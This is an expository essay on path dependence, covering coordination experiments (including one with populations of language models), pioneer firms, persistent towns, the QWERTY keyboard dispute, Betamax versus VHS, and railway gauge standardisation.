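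Real users of an entrenched technology can rarely switch so easily, because they own equipment and can't all choose again every few minutes. Bozzo (2009) raised a version of this objection soon after the paper appeared, arguing that the experiment did not really contain increasing returns in David's sense, so it was no surprise that people escaped. In the game, the number of users never grows, and neither platform improves with use. Hossain and Morgan did show that a temporary monopoly and a need to coordinate are not enough to trap a small group when switching is free.

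Heggedal and Helland then got a different result by changing a single payoff. When 48 students at a Norwegian business school played the original game, nearly everyone again chose the better platform. For another 60 students, they raised the reward for being on the worse platform with both people of the opposite type and nobody else of one's own type. In the version above, that reward went from 8 points to 19. Nobody can earn it once all four people have settled on one platform, so by standard theory it should not have affected where they settled. Yet in the version where the worse platform was also more expensive, the better platform's share stayed below 30 percent in the last ten periods, compared with above 80 percent in the unchanged game.

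The students seem to have repeated whatever had recently paid well, so an occasional windfall on the worse platform kept drawing them back. But they did not lock in to it, and the market never settled on either platform. In the final set of periods, 27 percent of choices differed from the same person's previous one, compared with 4 percent in the original game.

A head start for the worse platform also modestly lowered the chance that a student chose the better one, by about 11 percentage points with the changed payoffs and 9 points with the original ones, though the second estimate is less certain. Hossain and Morgan had found no such effect. Heggedal and Helland could not estimate its size very precisely, because the final set had only 27 markets and the incumbent sometimes differed in price as well as quality. But their result shows that the sixty successes depended on the particular payoffs.

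A follow-up study, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011), found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform even where two platforms could have coexisted. Players also converged on one platform when the two were identical, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*. Since neither platform was better in that case, the early moves of a few players probably decided which one won. The exception was when the better platform was also the riskier choice for someone unsure what others would do. Heggedal and Helland report that its market share then hovered around 50 to 60 percent.

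### Conventions and committed minorities

A convention, such as a word or a greeting, is often useful only because others follow it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people it takes to replace a convention.

The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round they paired the members at random, showed each pair a picture of a face, and had both players name it at the same time. Players earned money if their names matched and lost money otherwise. They did not know how large their group was, and they saw only their own choice and their partner's. Every group quickly agreed on a name. The researchers then introduced confederates who used the same alternative name in every round, whatever their partners did.

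The groups came in five pairs. In each pair, one group had a committed minority smaller than 25 percent and the other had one of 25 percent or more. With the smaller minorities, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. With minorities of 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members were using it, and with a minority of 31 percent, all of them were. The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

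In the researchers' model, people choose the name that would have worked best in their last twelve or so encounters. The tipping point for a large population is then 24.3 percent, and it stays well below half even if people remember more than a hundred encounters. Centola and colleagues warned that the 25 percent figure is not universal. Their players had no emotional attachment to the old name, although in the model a bias in its favour raised the threshold only slightly. The confederates also never gave up, whereas real campaigners lose out on every failed match until the others switch.

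This result suggests that early participants who set a convention may have a lasting effect, because the convention can survive scattered deviation indefinitely. But an organised latecomer with a quarter of the users can remove it. How fragile this makes the convention depends on the size of the population. A quarter of a group of 24 is six people, while recruiting a quarter of the world's typists would take a very large campaign.

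Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all since superseded. Each population consisted of copies of one model, usually 24. In every interaction, two copies each picked a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each copy saw the results of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group. Every population converged on one letter out of ten, and those of three of the four models did so within about fifteen rounds. Populations of 200 also converged.

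Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even where individual copies showed no preference. When Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, it picked M on its first move in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction the figure was 56 percent, because the model reacted differently to equivalent histories of success and failure depending on the letter. Further interactions amplified the difference until M usually became the convention. Testing the copies one at a time would not have revealed that the process favoured M.

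The same asymmetry affected how easily a convention could be overturned. The share of committed copies needed depended on the model and on which letter the population had started with, ranging from 2 percent for Llama 3 (one of the 48 copies in that test) to 67 percent for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed minority.

Ashery and colleagues cautioned that their results depend on the model, the prompt and the choice of letters, and that they paired copies at random, whereas real networks have structure. The results also do not carry over directly to people. Still, they challenge the idea of a single tipping point, because even a slight tendency towards one option, too small to detect in individuals, can determine which convention forms and how long an unfavoured one lasts.

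### Pioneer firms

To test whether early leads last for decades, researchers have to study real companies. Many marketing studies of the 1980s found that pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, kept large market shares. But those studies relied heavily on surveys of surviving businesses, which created a selection problem. Failed pioneers could not answer, and successful later entrants could describe themselves as pioneers.

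In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using publications from the time when each market began. They found that 47 percent of the pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10 percent, far below the earlier estimates. The firms that led their markets in the early growth phase had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Only 8 percent of these firms failed, and their average share was 28 percent.

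The comparison is biased toward early leaders, because Golder and Tellis identified them by success they had already achieved, whereas a pioneer needed only to be first. A fairer test compares pioneers with everyone who followed soon afterwards, including those that failed. In *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?*, Robinson and Min (2002) used old editions of a directory of manufacturers to compare 167 pioneers in American industrial goods with 267 early followers. The pioneers were more likely to survive. Robinson and Min attributed this to the pioneers' time alone in the market, which typically offset the extra risk of entering before anyone knew whether the product would work or sell.

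The two studies can both be right, because nearly half of pioneers may fail over a long period while early followers fail even more often. The studies also covered different markets, mainly consumer products for Golder and Tellis and goods sold to other businesses for Robinson and Min. Together, they suggest that being first helps a firm survive for a while but gives it little assurance of leading the market decades later.

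Neither study measures whether the pioneer's design survived. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. It used letters for columns and numbers for rows, so the top left cell was A1. Lotus 1-2-3 overtook it within a few years, and in 1985 Lotus bought the company that had written VisiCalc and stopped selling the program. The statistics would count VisiCalc as a failed pioneer, yet Lotus 1-2-3 kept the A1 labels, and Microsoft Excel uses them by default today. Microsoft's earlier spreadsheet, Multiplan, numbered both rows and columns, and Excel still offers that system as an option, so a workable alternative existed. VisiCalc's two programmers, Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston, therefore set a convention that has outlasted their product by decades, although it concerns a feature of little importance.

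Conversely, some firms survive by giving up their early design and adopting a rival's, so a firm's survival is a poor measure of its lasting influence. The long-run form of a technology depends more on whether later firms copy the pioneer than on whether the pioneer keeps its profits. Competition can even help a design last, because rivals that want the pioneer's customers have a reason to imitate what those customers already know.

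Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009), in *Does Quality Win?*, studied 19 categories of personal computer products and services, where one would expect network effects to protect early leaders. They measured quality using published product reviews. Both quality and network effects influenced market share, but quality mattered more. Market leadership changed often, usually soon after a rival overtook the leader in quality, and the best products did better than the first ones. Network effects also tended to strengthen the response to quality, presumably because once users started moving to a better product, others had more reason to follow.

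This is good evidence that early brands in a networked market are not safe, but it is weaker evidence about whether early designs last. Someone who switches word processors on the same computer keeps the operating system, the keyboard and often the old files, and file converters make switching easier still. Brands can therefore compete on quality while sharing an older standard that none of them would gain by leaving. Reviewers can also compare only existing products, not those that a different standard might have produced.

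### Towns that outlived their purpose

Towns and cities provide the longest records of whether early leads last. Before canals and railways, people who moved goods by river had to unload their boats at rapids and carry the cargo around them, a practice called portage. Towns grew up at these sites, and some also used the falling water to drive mills. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied portage sites in the American South, Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Many lie on the fall line, a geological boundary where rivers make their last drop before the coastal plain.

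Portage and small-scale water power lost their value more than a century ago, yet population is still concentrated where rivers cross the fall line, in cities such as Richmond, Virginia. People and firms apparently kept coming because others were already there, which is another form of increasing returns. Old buildings alone would not explain the pattern, because owners could have let them decay and rebuilt elsewhere.

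A study of Japan seems at first to show the opposite. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. Some cities suffered far more than others, so if a city's size depended mainly on its past size, the worst-hit ones should have stayed behind. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, found that the typical city regained its former place in the size ranking within about fifteen years. Even Hiroshima was back on its earlier growth path by 1975. From this and regional population data reaching back to prehistory, they concluded that lasting features of a location determine where cities are, while increasing returns make the big ones bigger.

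Towns on the fall line survived the loss of their original advantage, whereas bombing in Japan destroyed much of the cities themselves but left harbours, flat land, property rights, street plans and a general expectation that people would return. Davis and Weinstein could therefore show that not every large temporary shock resets a city's future. They can less easily show that geography alone brought people back, because former residents would also have chosen to rebuild where they expected their neighbours to be.

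Neither case shows that early participants had much control over the outcome. Boats had to stop at the rapids, and thousands of traders and settlers responded in the obvious way. The fall-line towns are strong evidence of persistence, and of path dependence in the sense that eighteenth-century conditions still shape the map. But no small group could claim to have put Richmond where it is by choosing arbitrarily among equally good sites.

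### Explaining the different results

Differences in quality between the options explain part of the disagreement. In the music worlds, songs of middling quality could finish almost anywhere in the rankings, while the ranks of the very best and worst varied less. Competition between identical platforms tipped either way, and competition between unequal ones usually tipped to the better platform. But a small gap in quality is not enough to make an early lead last, since false leads of 93 percent disappeared in van de Rijt's seven questions even though the options were fairly evenly matched.

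Those leads disappeared because people lost nothing by following their own taste. In the naming game, where the options were equally good and each mismatch cost money, the first convention held until a large organised minority opposed it. Hossain and Morgan's experiment fell in between, because a subject who switched alone lost points but could switch back in the next period. Real technologies usually have higher switching costs, so the experiments probably understate how long a technical standard can last and overstate how long popularity alone does.

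Whether an early lead lasts also depends on how familiar people are with the alternatives. People in the music experiment corrected a false ranking by listening to the songs, and product reviewers let computer buyers compare rival brands. When van de Rijt stopped people from seeing the less popular option, some errors became permanent. Cowan's bandit model produces errors of the same kind.

The remaining differences depend on what the researchers tracked. Songs and brands can rise and fall quickly because a customer can replace one without changing anything else. Many other decisions depend on a city, or on a specification that thousands of products use, and each of those decisions gives somebody a reason to keep it. An early participant is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect through a feature that others will build on than through a lead in sales.

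Directories and old newspapers record failed companies, but no comparable register exists for failed designs, so evidence about those designs has to come from individual cases.

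## Typewriter keyboards and video recorders

The QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters of its top row, is the most disputed of these cases. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used it to argue that a market can settle on a poor standard because of small, now-forgotten events. Critics have since discredited much of the evidence that the layout is poor, but they have done less to weaken the idea that early events explain why people still use it.

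### David's account

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, out of the typist's sight. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the typist might not notice until a string of repeated letters had appeared on the page. Sholes began with the keys in alphabetical order and, with backing from a promoter, James Densmore, spent years rearranging them to reduce jamming. In 1873 Densmore persuaded the arms maker Remington to manufacture the machine, and Remington's mechanics made the last few changes to the keyboard.

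The machine cost $125 and sold slowly. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon appeared, some with no typebars to jam. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer came with an "Ideal" keyboard, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the row where the fingers rest. Those ten letters are enough to spell more than 70 percent of English words.

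Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, and over the next ten years the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too. David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was first adapted to Remington's keyboard by its teachers. Typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in most offices, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Manufacturers adapted to typists because they could change a keyboard cheaply, while typists would have had to relearn a skill.

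David added that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system". His main evidence was a layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented with a colleague in the 1930s. US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

### The evidence for Dvorak's layout

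In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They retold the story in Reason's *Typing Errors*, where they describe searching several national libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy with an organisation called Dvorak International, in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

The table shows the main retraining tests that they discussed.

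| Test | Typists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 retrained on Dvorak's layout, 18 given more training on QWERTY | Speed rose 75 percent on Dvorak's layout after 83 hours, and 28 percent on QWERTY |
| US General Services Administration, 1956 | 10 retrained on Dvorak's layout, then compared with 10 QWERTY typists of matched skill | Retrained typists needed more than 25 four-hour days to regain their old speed, then improved more slowly than the QWERTY group |
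| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 retrained, no comparison group | 2.6 percent faster than before after 104 hours |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Retrained typists, no comparison group | Up to 97.6 percent of their old speed after 100 hours |

The Navy's comparison was badly skewed. For Dvorak's layout, the report measured progress from the first test to the last. For QWERTY, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, and averaging the first four was enough to cut the measured gain by almost half. The report also didn't explain how the Navy had chosen either group of typists. Earle Strong, the professor who ran the 1956 test, said Dvorak had conducted the Navy experiment himself. Dvorak was then a naval officer and the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies, and he owned the patent on the keyboard.

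Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that employers would have turned down an investment that returned 2,200 percent a year. David had pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay for a skill that its typists can take to another job. That could explain why firms ignored a small advantage, but it hardly explains why they ignored training that paid for itself in ten days.

Strong concluded that the government could not justify adopting Dvorak's layout, and official interest ended there. His test had a proper comparison group, but with ten typists in each group it was too small to measure a difference of a few percent reliably. Ergonomic studies suggest the difference is about that size. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay 2011) lists the three estimates that Liebowitz and Margolis cited, which put Dvorak's layout 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent ahead. Donald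 Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, gave Puffert a higher figure, about 10 percent.

The retraining tests show whether an experienced QWERTY typist should switch, but not which layout would have been better for people who had learned neither. Suppose a new layout is 5 percent faster and takes 100 hours to learn. Someone who types 250 hours a year would save about 12 hours a year and need more than eight years to recover the learning time. A full-time typist who types 1,500 hours a year would recover it in under a year and a half, unless the same practice on the old keyboard would have helped as much. A beginner has to learn some layout anyway and would benefit immediately, as long as suitable machines were easy to find. QWERTY could therefore be slightly worse than an available alternative without being worth replacing, which in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms is second-degree path dependence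 at most.

In a 2005 comment, the economist Brad DeLong agreed that nobody knew which keyboard was better, but argued that this was itself a market failure, because a good system for choosing standards would have found out after more than a century. The comment is reproduced in *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to David. Cowan's bandit model suggests that nobody found out because a gain of a few percent is worth little to any one employer, even though it is worth a lot to all typists together.

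### How QWERTY won

Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked a popular story about a typing contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a touch typist using a Remington, easily beat a man who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. According to the story, McGurrin was the only touch typist in the world, and his victory settled the choice of layout.

Newspaper reports from the time show that QWERTY did not owe its success to having the only good typist. At another contest a few weeks later, McGurrin typed 95.8 words a minute and the runner-up typed 95.2. In February 1889 *The New York Times* reported that Thomas Osborne had typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and that a colleague had typed 129 blindfolded. These speeds come from different events with different texts, so they can't show which keyboard was faster.

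Puffert replied that David's explanation had never depended on that contest. In it, the contest mainly helped to show that touch typing worked, when schools and manuals taught it only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that a rival manufacturer could have trained typists itself, since most offices buying their first machine had no typist yet. But as Puffert noted, they had no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years when QWERTY became dominant. The main gap in the history of this period is still the lack of evidence about how much training manufacturers gave.

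### Jams on the original machine

Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, asked how well the layout suited the machine that Sholes built. The 1873 typewriter had 44 typebars hanging in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. Levers connected the keys to the bars so that the top two rows, numbers and QWERTYUIOP, alternated around one half of the circle, with a number between each letter and the next. The bottom two rows alternated around the other half. In all, fourteen of the 26 letters had another letter beside them.

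According to a common story, Sholes obtained a list of the most frequent letter pairs in English and split them up. Kay calculated that this would hardly have helped. Two letters placed at random have only a 2 in 43 chance of being neighbours on the circle, so a random arrangement would probably have separated all twelve of the most common pairs. The alphabetical keyboard also separated them. Its jams would have come from fairly common pairs that would not make a short list, such as L and U. Kay found that QWERTY instead followed what he called an infrequency principle, which placed letters side by side only if they almost never occur together in English, as with F and V.

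In *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, Kay counted how often two successive letters in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would have used neighbouring typebars on a QWERTY machine. He also gives the figure for Dvorak's layout on the same kind of machine.

| Layout | Neighbouring bars struck in succession | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 1,000 words |
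| Dvorak | 2,358 | 60 words |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 26 words |

Half of the 146 cases came from proper names such as "John" and from the words "neighbor" and "enjoy" and their derivatives.

These are opportunities for a jam, and the number that would have caused one depends on the typist's speed. The comparison also uses Sholes's system of levers, which Dvorak never had to work with. Still, the gap is so large that QWERTY must have been a much better choice for this machine. The comparison doesn't show whether QWERTY was also good for the typist's fingers.

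The versions for other languages support the idea that the layout was designed deliberately. German uses Z often and Y rarely, and the German keyboard swaps them, which keeps Z away from other letters on the circle. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay counted the letter pairs affected by this change in a German novel and found 146 occurrences with the English layout and 14 with the German one.

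Spanish typists got the English layout without any such adaptation. The corresponding pairs occur 1,330 times in a Spanish novel, compared with once for the version made for Italian. Kay's tentative explanation is that the Spanish market seemed too small to justify the effort and that American manufacturers dominated exports. Liebowitz and Margolis had treated QWERTY's worldwide spread as a sign of its quality, since its early lead in America should have mattered little abroad. The Spanish case suggests that a dominant exporter could spread a layout to countries where it worked badly.

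### The inventors' letters

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) examines about 600 letters, patent applications and other papers from Densmore's collection in a Milwaukee museum. The papers contain surprisingly little about the keyboard. In November 1872 Densmore, the inventor's partner, used the new arrangement to type a letter to his stepson. He wrote that he had to unlearn as well as learn, but was getting used to it by the end of the letter. He thought the change made little difference, but added that "it is better to have them all alike". Densmore had noticed both the difficulty of switching and the benefit of a standard before Remington had made a single machine.

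The letters also refute the popular belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. In 1877 he worked out that 60 words a minute required six keystrokes a second, and that losing a twelfth of a second on each would halve the speed.

Galbraith and Kay argue that the partners said so little about the layout because the infrequency principle was a trade secret. The patent that Sholes applied for in 1875 shows the QWERTY keyboard in a drawing but claims only the mechanism. Dvorak's patent, by contrast, makes thirteen claims about his layout. To claim the arrangement, Sholes would have had to explain the reason for it, and competitors could then have designed their own versions.

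This is possible, but the partners' silence is weak evidence that they were keeping a secret. They may have written little about the keyboard because they saw it as one minor repair among dozens, which Galbraith and Kay acknowledge it would have been at the time. In 1877 the partners were still discussing extra keys and rows that would have changed the arrangement. The case for deliberate design rests on the letter-pair counts and would be just as strong without any secrecy.

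### Three separate questions

Kay has used the same counts to argue both sides of the dispute. In 2011 he thought they strongly supported David and Arthur, because people still use the layout even though the problem it solved no longer exists. By 2013 he thought the counts were evidence against David and Arthur, because a deliberate solution to a serious problem is not a historical accident. Both conclusions are reasonable, since the first is about why the layout lasted and the second is about where it came from.

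Sholes and Densmore designed the QWERTY layout deliberately. In David's account too, Sholes moved the keys to prevent jams. The accident, for David, was that touch typing developed on the machine that happened to have this layout, and the counts are not evidence for or against that.

Whether QWERTY was inferior when the market adopted it depends on the machine. It was excellent on Sholes's design because it reduced jamming, which mattered more than finger speed. Machines without typebars didn't have this problem, and the Ideal keyboard may have been faster on them. Tests of Dvorak's layout can't settle the question, because he designed it some forty years after the industry chose QWERTY. David's claim that the industry chose the wrong system is therefore unproven, and it is probably false for the first machines.

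Manufacturers kept QWERTY even when a new typewriter design suited it badly. From the mid-1890s, they began to sell machines that struck the front of the paper, where the typist could see the text. The typebars on these machines were arranged differently, and Kay reports that QWERTY had severe problems with jamming on them. Sholes himself could not replace QWERTY. Two patents that he filed in 1881 and 1889 together describe a machine that would have cut the number of neighbouring pairs in Twain's book to 59, compared with 238 for QWERTY on an 1896 Remington. But by the end of the 1880s QWERTY was already close to becoming the industry standard, and the improvement was too small to matter.

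Galbraith and Kay argue that today's users stay with QWERTY by choice, because free software can rearrange the keys of any computer, yet hardly anyone uses it to adopt another layout. But the software only removes the cost of changing the keyboard. Users still have to retrain, and they still find QWERTY on everyone else's computer. Those obstacles can keep QWERTY locked in whether or not it is inferior.

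The French keyboard is perhaps the clearest evidence that early layouts still affect how people type. It puts A, one of the most common letters in French, on the top row and the rare Q on the home row, where the fingers rest. This is hard to justify by ease of typing, and it no longer serves a mechanical purpose, since typebars disappeared from offices decades ago. French typists still use the layout because earlier French typists learned it.

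*In the Church of Path Dependence* also quotes Arthur's reply to Kay that the keyboard had become a rallying point for the larger question of whether markets can lock in to inferior outcomes. Doubts about one example don't refute Arthur's models. But economists cited this example most often, and without proof that QWERTY was inferior, it supports only the weaker claim that an early choice can persist after the reasons for it are gone.

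The keyboard does best on the persistence test, since its layout has lasted about 150 years through several complete changes of machinery. The outcome was probably open around 1880, when few people could type and several layouts were on sale. Agency is harder to establish, because two men chose the arrangement but typing teachers, Remington's sales staff and rival manufacturers made it the standard. The keyboard fails the foresight test because Sholes and Densmore were trying to prevent jams and could not have known about touch typing or computers. The effect also seems to be small. Galbraith and Kay cite a study of 168,000 volunteers which found that self-taught typists using fewer fingers can be almost as fast as trained ones.

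### Betamax and VHS

The makers of the first home video recorders had much more control over their technology than Sholes did, but their designs disappeared sooner. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and JVC followed in 1976 with VHS, which used incompatible cassettes. Sony led at first, but VHS had won by the late 1980s.

Arthur attributed VHS's win over Betamax to film rental. Shops stocked more titles for the system with more users, and new buyers chose the system with more titles. He tentatively suggested that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the outcome was not the best one.

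Puffert, drawing on a 1992 history by Cusumano and colleagues, reports that the rental effect explains why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax, but that VHS was already well ahead when the rental market emerged. Cusumano and colleagues attributed that lead to three decisions. JVC shared its system with several major manufacturers, while Sony went ahead without important partners. The VHS group quickly built a large manufacturing capacity. And JVC chose a longer recording time, while Sony chose a compact cassette that at first could not hold a full American football game. As VHS pulled ahead, more manufacturers and distributors backed it because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard.

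Liebowitz and Margolis thought that VHS suited buyers better. Puffert accepts that their substantial evidence disproved the story that the worse system won. Liebowitz later argued that the larger VHS cassette was a permanent advantage because it held more tape, so the tape could run faster for any given recording time and produce a better picture. Puffert still disagrees about the process. He thinks the companies' deliberate decisions and the self-reinforcing growth of VHS worked together, so evidence of good strategy does not rule out path dependence.

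VHS then lost its position to DVDs, which reached the market in the late 1990s. DVD manufacturers had agreed on a common format in advance, which avoided another contest. Streaming later removed the need for a disc. Funai, a Japanese company that described itself as the last maker of VHS recorders, stopped making them in 2016.

People could leave VHS much more easily than QWERTY. A household could connect a disc player to the same television, keep the old recorder and change over one film at a time, without having to unlearn a skill. Most buyers could also see at once that discs had a sharper picture and needed no rewinding, whereas typists who switched to Dvorak's layout could expect a few percent more speed after weeks of practice.

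Video recorders give almost the opposite results to the keyboard on the four tests. Agency is strong, because a few managers and engineers at two companies decided the size of the cassette and who could make the machines. The outcome was probably open at the start, although less so if longer recording was as decisive as Liebowitz and Margolis believed. Persistence is weak, since VHS dominated for about two decades before discs replaced it, and neither discs nor streaming depends on the dimensions of its cassette. JVC showed some commercial foresight by prioritizing recording time, but Sony was studying the same buyers and bet on a smaller cassette.

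## Railway gauges and electricity supply

A household could replace its video recorder whatever its neighbours did, but a railway that changes its gauge, the distance between the rails, can easily exchange trains only with lines of the new width. Similarly, an electricity company has to supply the lamps and motors its customers already own. Early choices in both industries therefore look hard to reverse, and some have lasted well over a century. But companies reversed others within a few decades, in one case converting 13,000 miles of track in two days.

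### The colliery gauge

*Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert 2001) traces standard gauge, 4 feet 8.5 inches (1,435 mm), to coal lines near Newcastle. George Stephenson first experimented with steam locomotives there in the 1810s, on rails 4 feet 8 inches apart. He kept that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. The railway opened in 1830 and was the first line designed only for steam. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had simply adopted the gauge already used in his home region.

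A rival team had bid for the same contract with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks the line would almost surely have had a different gauge if Stephenson had not built it. Once the line was running, railways that connected to it copied its gauge. Stephenson and the engineers he trained took the gauge to other parts of Britain and to the Continent, where local engineers accepted it as part of best current practice. In 2000 about 58 percent of the world's railways used this gauge.

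Puffert also simulated the process on an imaginary continent with 256 local railways and two gauges. In Arthur's model, all earlier users count equally, but here the builder of each line gives extra weight to the line's immediate neighbours, and railways can convert later if the benefit exceeds the cost. When engineers were evenly split between the gauges, 79 percent of the runs ended with a single gauge everywhere. On average, two-thirds of later lines ended up with the gauge of the first line built. If the first four lines happened to share a gauge, the figure was 91 percent.

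In the simulation, a modest delay made it much harder to change course. In one set of runs, every new builder strongly preferred the other gauge once 64 lines existed, and that gauge ended up with 57 percent of the lines on average. When the preference changed after 72 lines, it ended up with only 28 percent. The exact cut-off depends on the values Puffert chose and on his assumption of a flat continent without cities or mountains.

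### Brunel's broad gauge

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway from London to Bristol, chose a gauge of 7 feet in the 1830s because he wanted faster and more powerful engines. In 1838 he wrote that a different gauge "amounts to a prohibition" for almost any railway running north from London, since such a railway would depend on existing lines. But he expected the Great Western to serve a separate district in the west, where this would not matter.

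By 1845 the two gauges met at Gloucester, and the government appointed a commission to investigate. The Spectator's *Uniformity of Gauge* reproduced the commission's report in May 1846. After watching trials of both kinds of engine, the commissioners accepted that broad-gauge engines could go faster with the same load and generally pull heavier loads at the same speed. They still recommended the narrow gauge for all new public railways.

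The commissioners took into account that the narrow gauge already had 1,901 miles of track against 274 for the broad, but they also had other reasons for preferring it. They thought goods traffic mattered more than the speed of express trains, and that narrow-gauge wagons were better suited to carrying goods. The broad gauge also cost more to build, and they found no savings to offset the expense. Brunel had planned for large trains, but the public wanted frequent ones. The average Great Western train carried about 47 passengers in carriages that could hold 224.

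The commissioners also examined four kinds of converter and rejected them all. One was an axle on which the wheels could slide to fit either gauge. They considered it dangerous because an attendant might have to adjust a hundred wagons in a hurry at night. Another was a loose box, much like a modern shipping container, that workers could lift from one truck to another. It had usually failed in trials, even on regular coal traffic. The other two were carrying narrow-gauge wagons on top of broad-gauge trucks and moving carriage bodies between sets of wheels.

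They did not claim that Stephenson's gauge was the best. Several engineers had told them that something between 5 and 6 feet would be better, but changing every railway in the country would have been far too expensive. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 16 June 1846 records that Sir George Clerk, speaking for the government, also thought it highly probable that a country starting afresh would choose a somewhat wider gauge.

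Clerk's proposals were weaker than the commission's. They allowed the broad gauge in South Wales and on some lines south of the London to Bristol route, and left existing track alone. Conversion would have cost about £1 million, and the government would not impose that cost on the companies or the public. Another member, Henry Labouchere, argued that competition between the two systems had benefited passengers and that Parliament should not suppress one of them so early.

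The broad gauge therefore survived for another 46 years. As the Great Western absorbed standard-gauge lines, it laid a third rail on its main routes so that trains of both gauges could use them. The third rail was expensive, but it worked as a converter between the two gauges and let the company change its network in stages from 1868. Workers converted the last 213 miles of track over a weekend in May 1892, according to Network Rail's *Why the end of the gauge war didn’t standardise Britain’s railway* (2021).

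### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

American railways widely used six gauges until the 1880s. Some had trivial origins. For example, a railway in Ohio bought a surplus locomotive built for track 4 feet 10 inches wide, and the region's network grew from that line. Most regions had moved to standard gauge by the early 1880s, but about 70 percent of the track in the South was still 5 feet wide. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) studies how the South converted its track.

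At the edge of the region, workers lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped its wheel assemblies for ones of the other gauge. Changing a car took a few minutes, but a train could wait a long time for its turn. The mismatched cars then had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves. The Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway spent $33,355 on these exchanges in 1885, or 21 percent of its net income.

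Few railways had a reason to convert alone. If a line at the border changed its gauge, the break would only move to the other end of that line. If an interior line converted, freight from the North would have to cross two breaks. Gross modelled this as a game with two stable outcomes, in which either all railways convert or none do.

The railways could already coordinate through the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that set freight rates and divided up traffic. Its members agreed in July 1885 to convert, and in February 1886 they chose the dates. On 31 May and 1 June, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new width of 4 feet 9 inches matched the Pennsylvania Railroad's, an important connection, and was close enough to standard gauge for trains to run on both.

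Gross estimates that the conversion cost at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile. The Cincinnati line paid nearly twice the rate used in that estimate, but its conversion still cost only about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks of gauge. The British estimate of 1846 comes to about £3,600 a mile. It included altering or replacing engines and carriages for a gauge more than two feet narrower. The Great Western's rails also lay on long timbers buried in the ground, whereas American crews could pull up the spikes and slide the rail across.

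To measure the effects, Gross used the cartel's traffic records for 52 routes from northern ports to inland southern cities. Steamships had never crossed the breaks of gauge, so they served as a comparison. On the shortest route, about 500 miles, rail traffic rose by an estimated 50 percent and steamship traffic fell by 30 percent. The effect disappeared at around 700 to 750 miles, because the delay at the border added relatively little to a long journey.

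Total shipments grew no faster on the short routes than on the long ones, and the cartel did not lower its prices. The railways seem to have kept most of the gain. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, the largest railway in the South, had risen 17 percentage points more than expected from the market for railway shares. Gross notes that the records stop in 1890, perhaps too early to show growth in trade. He also thinks the South might have converted eventually without a cartel, but later or more gradually.

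### Where the gauges never met

Other countries had no such organisation, or had too little to gain from a change. In the early 1850s the Australian colony of New South Wales chose a gauge of 5 feet 3 inches and persuaded Victoria and South Australia to do the same. New South Wales then replaced its chief engineer and switched to standard gauge on the new engineer's advice. Victoria had already ordered equipment, so it appealed to the British colonial administration, which refused to intervene.

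Fixing Australia's mismatched railway gauges would have cost between £15,000 and £20,000 in 1853. By 1913 the estimate was £12.1 million, and the state governments could not agree on how to divide it. From 1957 the national government paid for standard-gauge routes linking the state capitals. Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* still describes breaks of gauge within Australia and India as expensive burdens on commerce.

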